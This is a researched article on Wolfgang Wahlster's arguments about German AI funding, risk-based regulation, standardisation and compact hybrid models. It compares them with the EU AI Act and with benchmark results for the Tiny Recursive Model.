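The steering committee published its own position paper during the coronavirus pandemic. The English edition, *Securing the future with AI*, argues that AI can help the economy and the state withstand shocks and recover from them. AI systems can find alternative suppliers, monitor machines from a distance and search millions of molecules for possible drugs. The committee also acknowledged that, as the pandemic had shown, AI is of little use in a new kind of crisis if there are no suitable data to train it on.

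Its second theme was digital sovereignty, the freedom to decide how the digital transformation should proceed. To achieve this, the committee wanted Europe to have access to data and key technologies, people with the skills to judge them, and a single digital market. It recommended secure European data spaces, independent cloud services and more training. It also wanted independent certification to show that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, but not so much regulation that innovation would slow. The committee wanted Europe to avoid one-sided dependence on foreign suppliers without cutting itself off from them.

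All members of the committee share responsibility for this text, but some passages can be linked to Wahlster. The section on a new generation of AI cites two of his publications from 2020. In it, the committee contends that Germany has a decisive advantage in hybrid systems because its companies have collected engineering knowledge over decades. In a statement printed under his name, Wahlster compares AI with pupils, who learn from textbooks and teachers as well as from large amounts of data. He argues that systems able to extract knowledge from technical literature would misread data less often and could cope with situations for which no data exist. The committee adopted the general idea, but the comparison with pupils is his own.

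### Recent work and influence

The working groups published nine papers and short guides in 2024 and five more by September 2025. *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, the third progress report of Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists these publications, whose subject matter has moved well beyond robots and cars.

| Working group | Subjects of publications, 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technological enablers and data science | AI on local devices (with the security and law group); explainable AI |
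| Work and human-machine interaction | Skills shortages; cultural change in companies |
| Security, privacy, law and ethics | Elections; AI in the courts |
| Innovation and business models | Successful use of AI in companies |
| Mobility | Trust in AI-based transport |
| Health and care | Drug development; hospital processes; EU rules for medical devices |
| Learning robots | Learning through interaction with people |

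The other two publications were short guides to the EU's AI Act and to artificial general intelligence. The platform also runs an online map of AI in Germany, which listed 1,260 applications and 733 degree programmes in September 2025. It plans to work on efficient AI, protection against misuse and a comparison of regulation in different countries.

Some of the forum's technical ideas have lasted. Volker Tresp, who leads the first working group with Ute Schmid, said in the progress report that generative AI was starting to be used in robotics for tasks such as mission planning, while classical or hybrid systems still led in fast, low-level control. He considered methods based on formal logic more suitable for checking the logic of railway signal boxes, because every statement must be provable. This supports Wahlster's case for combining methods, although Wahlster had thought neural networks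 attractive for quick reactions and had assigned planning to formal methods.

The platform's influence on the federal AI strategy is much harder to establish. Anja Karliczek, then research minister and co-chair, used her statement in the 2020 position paper to promote the strategy and the AI competence centres it supported. The committee recommended such centres for spreading AI skills, which endorsed existing government policy. In 2025, acatech's president Claudia Eckert urged Germany to invest above all in AI for particular fields, a position close to Wahlster's. The research minister, Dorothee Bär, wrote in the same progress report that the government wanted AI to account for a tenth of economic output by 2030. She praised the platform for bringing experts together and examining ethical questions, but did not credit it with any particular measure.

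## What Wahlster argued on AI funding and regulation

Plattform Lernende Systeme has published two longer texts in which Wahlster speaks for himself rather than for a committee. The earlier is a 2020 interview in its *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society*. He gave it with Tanja Rückert, a Bosch manager who also sat on the steering committee. The later is a short article on small AI models.

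### Where the money should go

In the interview, Wahlster advised Germany not to compete in consumer AI. Companies such as Amazon and Alibaba dominated online retail, and he saw no point in investing heavily in a field where Germany could no longer catch up worldwide. He wanted research and industry to concentrate on industrial AI, business software and collaborative robots, which work alongside people. He claimed that Germany was two to three years ahead of China and the United States in industrial AI, which includes production planning and systems that assist workers.

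He gave no evidence for this figure. His advice may have been right, but his institute stood to gain from it, because the fields he chose matched DFKI's robot research and its ties to SAP, his first example of a strong software company.

Wahlster thought Germany was on the right course in research and called its public funding for AI research good by international comparison. He wanted basic research and projects with industry to start at the same time. The main change he proposed was that public tenders, for example in urban transport, should go to the most innovative project rather than the cheapest. He said that authorities in the United States and China already bought this way, often from AI start-ups, and he accepted that the German state would have to take more risks.

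This is probably his most practical suggestion, because a large first customer can help a young company more than a grant. It is also hard to carry out fairly, because choosing the most innovative offer takes judgment and is harder for an official to defend than choosing the cheapest. The people qualified to judge often work at institutes like DFKI, which have industrial partners of their own.

Rückert was less satisfied. She said that some smaller companies could not afford to invest in AI and that the pandemic was probably making this worse. She also wanted politicians to examine whether they could coordinate the funding programmes more closely.

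### The federal money and Germany's position

The federal government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018 and planned to invest €3 billion through the end of 2025. In December 2020 it raised the sum to €5 billion, using money from its economic stimulus programme. This is an average of roughly €700 million a year over seven years.

Germany's research record supports Wahlster's confidence, although his claim was about money rather than research output. Katharina Morik, a professor of artificial intelligence in Dortmund, reported in the same publication that Germany ranked sixth worldwide in AI papers published in 2018 and third in citations, behind the United States and Britain. According to an OECD review of AI in Germany, German researchers have done pioneering work in all the important branches of the field.

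Another of the platform's experts disagrees with Wahlster about funding. Marius Lindauer, a professor of machine learning in Hanover, argues in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe* that Germany invests less in AI research and infrastructure than the United States and China, and he wants a significant increase. He also complains of bureaucracy and a fear of risk, which fits Wahlster's remarks on tenders. They disagree about funding partly because Wahlster spoke only of support for research, whereas Lindauer, writing several years later, included infrastructure.

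Computing power is now the clearest gap. The economist Monika Schnitzer told FAZ (2026) that Europe had 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity but 20 per cent of its economic output. The EU's InvestAI initiative is meant to mobilise €200 billion, partly for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. That is 40 times the budget of the German strategy, although it covers the whole EU and serves different purposes.

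The claimed lead in industrial AI is harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure it in years. More recent statements make it doubtful that Germany still has one. In April 2026, the Research Council warned about Chinese and American competitors in a paper that lists Wahlster as a contributor. In a talk at the Hannover Messe that month, Wahlster argued for closer cooperation with China on industrial AI. The announcement in DFKI's *AI as a Transformer* describes Germany and China as having the same priorities and does not mention a German lead. Morik, too, has since observed that German companies are slow to put AI to commercial use.

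His advice to leave the consumer market to others has another weakness, because it depended on consumer and industrial AI remaining separate businesses. ChatGPT began as a consumer product, and companies now use the same kind of model to write software and run parts of their operations. Firms that Germany could not hope to catch in the consumer market have therefore become suppliers to industry. The advice still looks sound for online retail, which was Wahlster's own example.

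### The risk pyramid

Wahlster proposed regulating AI uses according to a pyramid of risk. He wanted a complete ban on procedures at the top, such as direct communication between brains and stimulating someone's brain outside medicine to make them act involuntarily. He called weapons that select their own victims unethical, but did not clearly say whether they belonged in the banned class. He placed a chatbot that recommends recipes at the bottom and saw no sense in certifying it. At this level he wanted as little regulation as possible, to avoid holding up innovation.

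The federal government's Data Ethics Commission had already proposed the idea in October 2019, as a pyramid with five levels ranging from uses that need no special rules to uses that the state should ban. The EU later based its AI Act, adopted in 2024, on the same principle.

| Use of AI | Wahlster in 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Making people act against their will | Ban on brain stimulation for this purpose, except in medicine | Ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |
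| Weapons that choose their victims | Unethical | Exempt, like all purely military systems |
| Decisions on jobs, credit or border control | Not discussed | High risk, with checks before the system reaches the market |
| Recipe chatbot | As little regulation as possible | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| General-purpose models | Not discussed | Separate duties, stricter for the most capable models |

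Wahlster described the two ends of the pyramid, where agreement is easiest, but most of the difficult decisions are in the middle. Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, explained in *AI in Europe* in September 2025 how the Act handles them. It classifies a system as high-risk mainly by the field in which people use it, whatever the technology, and the European Commission can add new fields. Janal considers this sensible because not every application needs an assessment of safety and fundamental rights in advance, which is essentially Wahlster's argument about the recipe chatbot.

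His worry about overregulation also has some support from industry. Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier Aumovio welcomed the Act as a reliable framework, but warned that its documentation requirements could make products more expensive. She added that AI is advancing so fast that fitting it into traditional processes can slow innovation considerably, and that a product might be out of date before production begins.

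The developer of a general-purpose model cannot place it on a single level of a pyramid of uses, because the same model can suggest a recipe, assess a job applicant or help someone attack a computer network. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models.

Neither Wahlster nor Rückert discussed whether people could lose control of a highly capable AI system. A partial explanation is that the platform, in the same publication, classed every system then existing as "weak AI", able to solve problems only in limited contexts. On that view, the main dangers were people misusing systems and manufacturers selling faulty ones, and a pyramid of uses is a reasonable way to address both.

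### Certification and the standardisation roadmap

Wahlster wanted certificates for risky AI products. He argued that people would trust a system only if it could make its proposals understandable and if its training data came from reliable sources and were free of errors and bias. A certificate would also help protect manufacturers from legal claims over faulty products. Finally, he said that whoever set the standards would later dominate the market.

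In October 2019 the German standards institute DIN named Wahlster chair of the steering group for a national roadmap on AI standardisation (DIN, 2019). He promised an overview of existing standards and a list of missing ones ranked by urgency, above all for the quality, traceability, explainability and reliability of AI.

The group included officials from the research and economics ministries, a member of the Bundestag and managers from Siemens, Bosch and IBM, according to DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021). Jana Koehler represented DFKI. DIN listed Wahlster under the Plattform Lernende Systeme, although he was still DFKI's adviser.

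Wahlster and DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, published DIN and DKE's 200-page *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). About 300 experts from industry, science, politics and civil society contributed to it. Wahlster's group coordinated their work, according to DIN and DKE, the standards body for electrical engineering. DIN's *AI – Made in Germany* (2020) presents the roadmap as a key measure of the federal AI strategy. Wahlster and Winterhalter also published the second edition, DIN's *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022). With so many contributors, it would be wrong to treat the roadmap's recommendations as Wahlster's own.

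The work led to new specifications and committees, which DIN lists as addressing needs the roadmap identified. They include a scheme for assessing the risks of an AI system throughout its life, a specification on explainability, another on measuring uncertainty in machine learning, and a committee on AI in medicine. The first two closely match what Wahlster had called for in 2019 and 2020.

His commercial argument has remained popular in government. In her foreword to the final report of Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission on competition and AI, the minister Katherina Reiche wrote that Germany could either watch others set the standards or help write the rules. Wahlster said in 2020 that Germany was the first country with such a roadmap, but the leading AI models still come from American companies, which won customers without waiting for formal standards.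 Standards probably bring more market power in manufacturing, where machines from different suppliers have to work together.

### The case for small models

Wahlster's article "Compact, hybrid and autonomous", part of *AI in Europe*, is undated, but he almost certainly wrote it in the last three months of 2025. He mentions a model published in October 2025 and the government's plans for "next year", and a stored copy of the page from 18 December 2025 already has his name on it.

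He argues that industry will often do better with several small language models than with one huge one. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to a white paper by Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, there is no generally accepted limit between small and large models. It quotes Nvidia researchers who consider a model small if it can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

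Wahlster argues that small models are usually faster, cheaper and easier to manage than large ones, and that they need several orders of magnitude less energy, often with no loss of performance in a specific application. He also expects them to produce fewer made-up answers, because a large model can mix up facts about similar topics from very different fields. He still considers large models the best choice for systems that answer questions on any subject.

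Wahlster's second argument is for hybrid AI, which combines symbolic methods, based on logic, with numerical methods such as neural networks. He says AI research has alternated between the two for fifty years. Each side in turn promised too much and disappointed industry and public funders. He now sees broad agreement that combinations are often best, and cites Google's Gemini system, which uses neural networks together with knowledge graphs (structured collections of facts). The symbolic part can make a result easier to explain. It can also check an answer before the user receives it and catch a likely misunderstanding.

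The third part is autonomy. Wahlster's "agentic AI" assesses a situation, makes a plan and carries it out, and can delegate tasks to other agents over a longer period. He does not explain how people would supervise or stop these agents, which is surprising because in 2017 he had worked out in detail how a car should hand control back to its driver.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Wahlster's main example is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has seven million parameters. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) tested it on Sudokus, mazes and the ARC-AGI puzzles. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

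TRM starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer and a set of internal notes in the form of numbers. A small network revises the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer. It runs this cycle three times in each improvement step, for up to 16 steps, so it can do a great deal of computing with few parameters.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
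| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini-high | Unknown | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok-4, thinking mode | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Specially built system using Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6 | 29.4 |

These are Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures. Wahlster was right that TRM had beaten many large models with less than 0.01 per cent of their parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that *Less is More* won first place among the papers in the ARC Prize competition. He left out the two Grok-4 results, which were already far ahead of TRM's.

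The gap has since grown much wider. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026. In the same month, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) presented a simplified successor to TRM that gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only half a point on ARC-AGI-2. Wahlster had used TRM to question the belief that bigger is always better, but on ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the two tests, the evidence now favours the large models.

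TRM was a poor example for his argument because it is not a language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately on each kind of puzzle, and the version that solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus solved no mazes.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found further limits in a published version of the model. It scored 40 per cent with voting across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, but 29.25 per cent with a single attempt. When they removed the label that identifies each puzzle, the score fell to zero. Wahlster attributed the model's success to its many feedback loops, but this version reached 38.25 per cent after the first loop and only 40.5 per cent after the last.

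None of this refutes his claim about cost in industry. An ARC-AGI score measures how well a system works out unfamiliar rules, whereas a machine that inspects welds performs one known task thousands of times a day. Its owner cares about the price and speed of each inspection and whether the data can stay in the factory. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM was much faster and needed far less memory than an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that they had trained on the same puzzles. Small models can also excel at a single task. Glass and colleagues cite a variant of TRM that solves 98.75 per cent of very hard Sudokus.

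Only a comparison of total costs in real factories could settle the matter. A company that uses small models may have to build and maintain a separate one for each job, while a rented large model can do many jobs without special training. Wahlster gives no figures for either approach.

### What he wanted from the High-Tech Agenda

The research ministry's High-Tech Agenda already treats AI as a key technology. Wahlster wanted the government to use 2026 to work out detailed measures and a research roadmap for industrial models that are compact, hybrid and autonomous. He argued that, besides text, developers should train these models on tables, series of measurements, sequences of actions and models of business processes. He described these as the most important data for SAP, Siemens, Telekom and the retailer Schwarz, and for most medium-sized companies. He also praised the AI Grid, a programme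 under the agenda that gives more than 300 young researchers mentors and international contacts.

Wahlster's request for other kinds of data is the most convincing part of his argument, because it does not depend on small models being better. Large models could also learn from factory data if companies were willing to share it. The rest of his argument would suit DFKI very well. In a 2026 issue of its magazine, DFKI promotes hybrid AI and small, specialised language models in much the same terms as he does.

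Wahlster also suggested that models like TRM cast doubt on the need for ever more specialised hardware. Jan Plogsties, head of the generative AI department at a Fraunhofer institute, gives a reason for caution in Fraunhofer IIS's *LLMs in Transition* (2026). He reports that more specialised processors are coming onto the market and calls running models on small devices, in vehicles and in industrial systems a key research question. Wahlster himself discussed such processors as a field for cooperation with China in a talk in Hannover in April 2026. He said that Germany and China now both promote very small language models, hybrid methods and autonomous systems in their national AI plans. In October 2026 the platform released a video in which he reviews the history and strengths of German AI research, according to the science news service idw (2026).

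Half an hour after Wahlster's talk in Hannover ended, DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, spoke in the same hall in favour of AI gigafactories. According to DFKI's announcement, growth and innovation in Europe will stall without substantial investment in computing infrastructure. The two positions are compatible, since companies can train models in large computing centres and run smaller ones in their factories. But the government still has to decide how much to spend on each, and Wahlster's article is of little help in making that decision.
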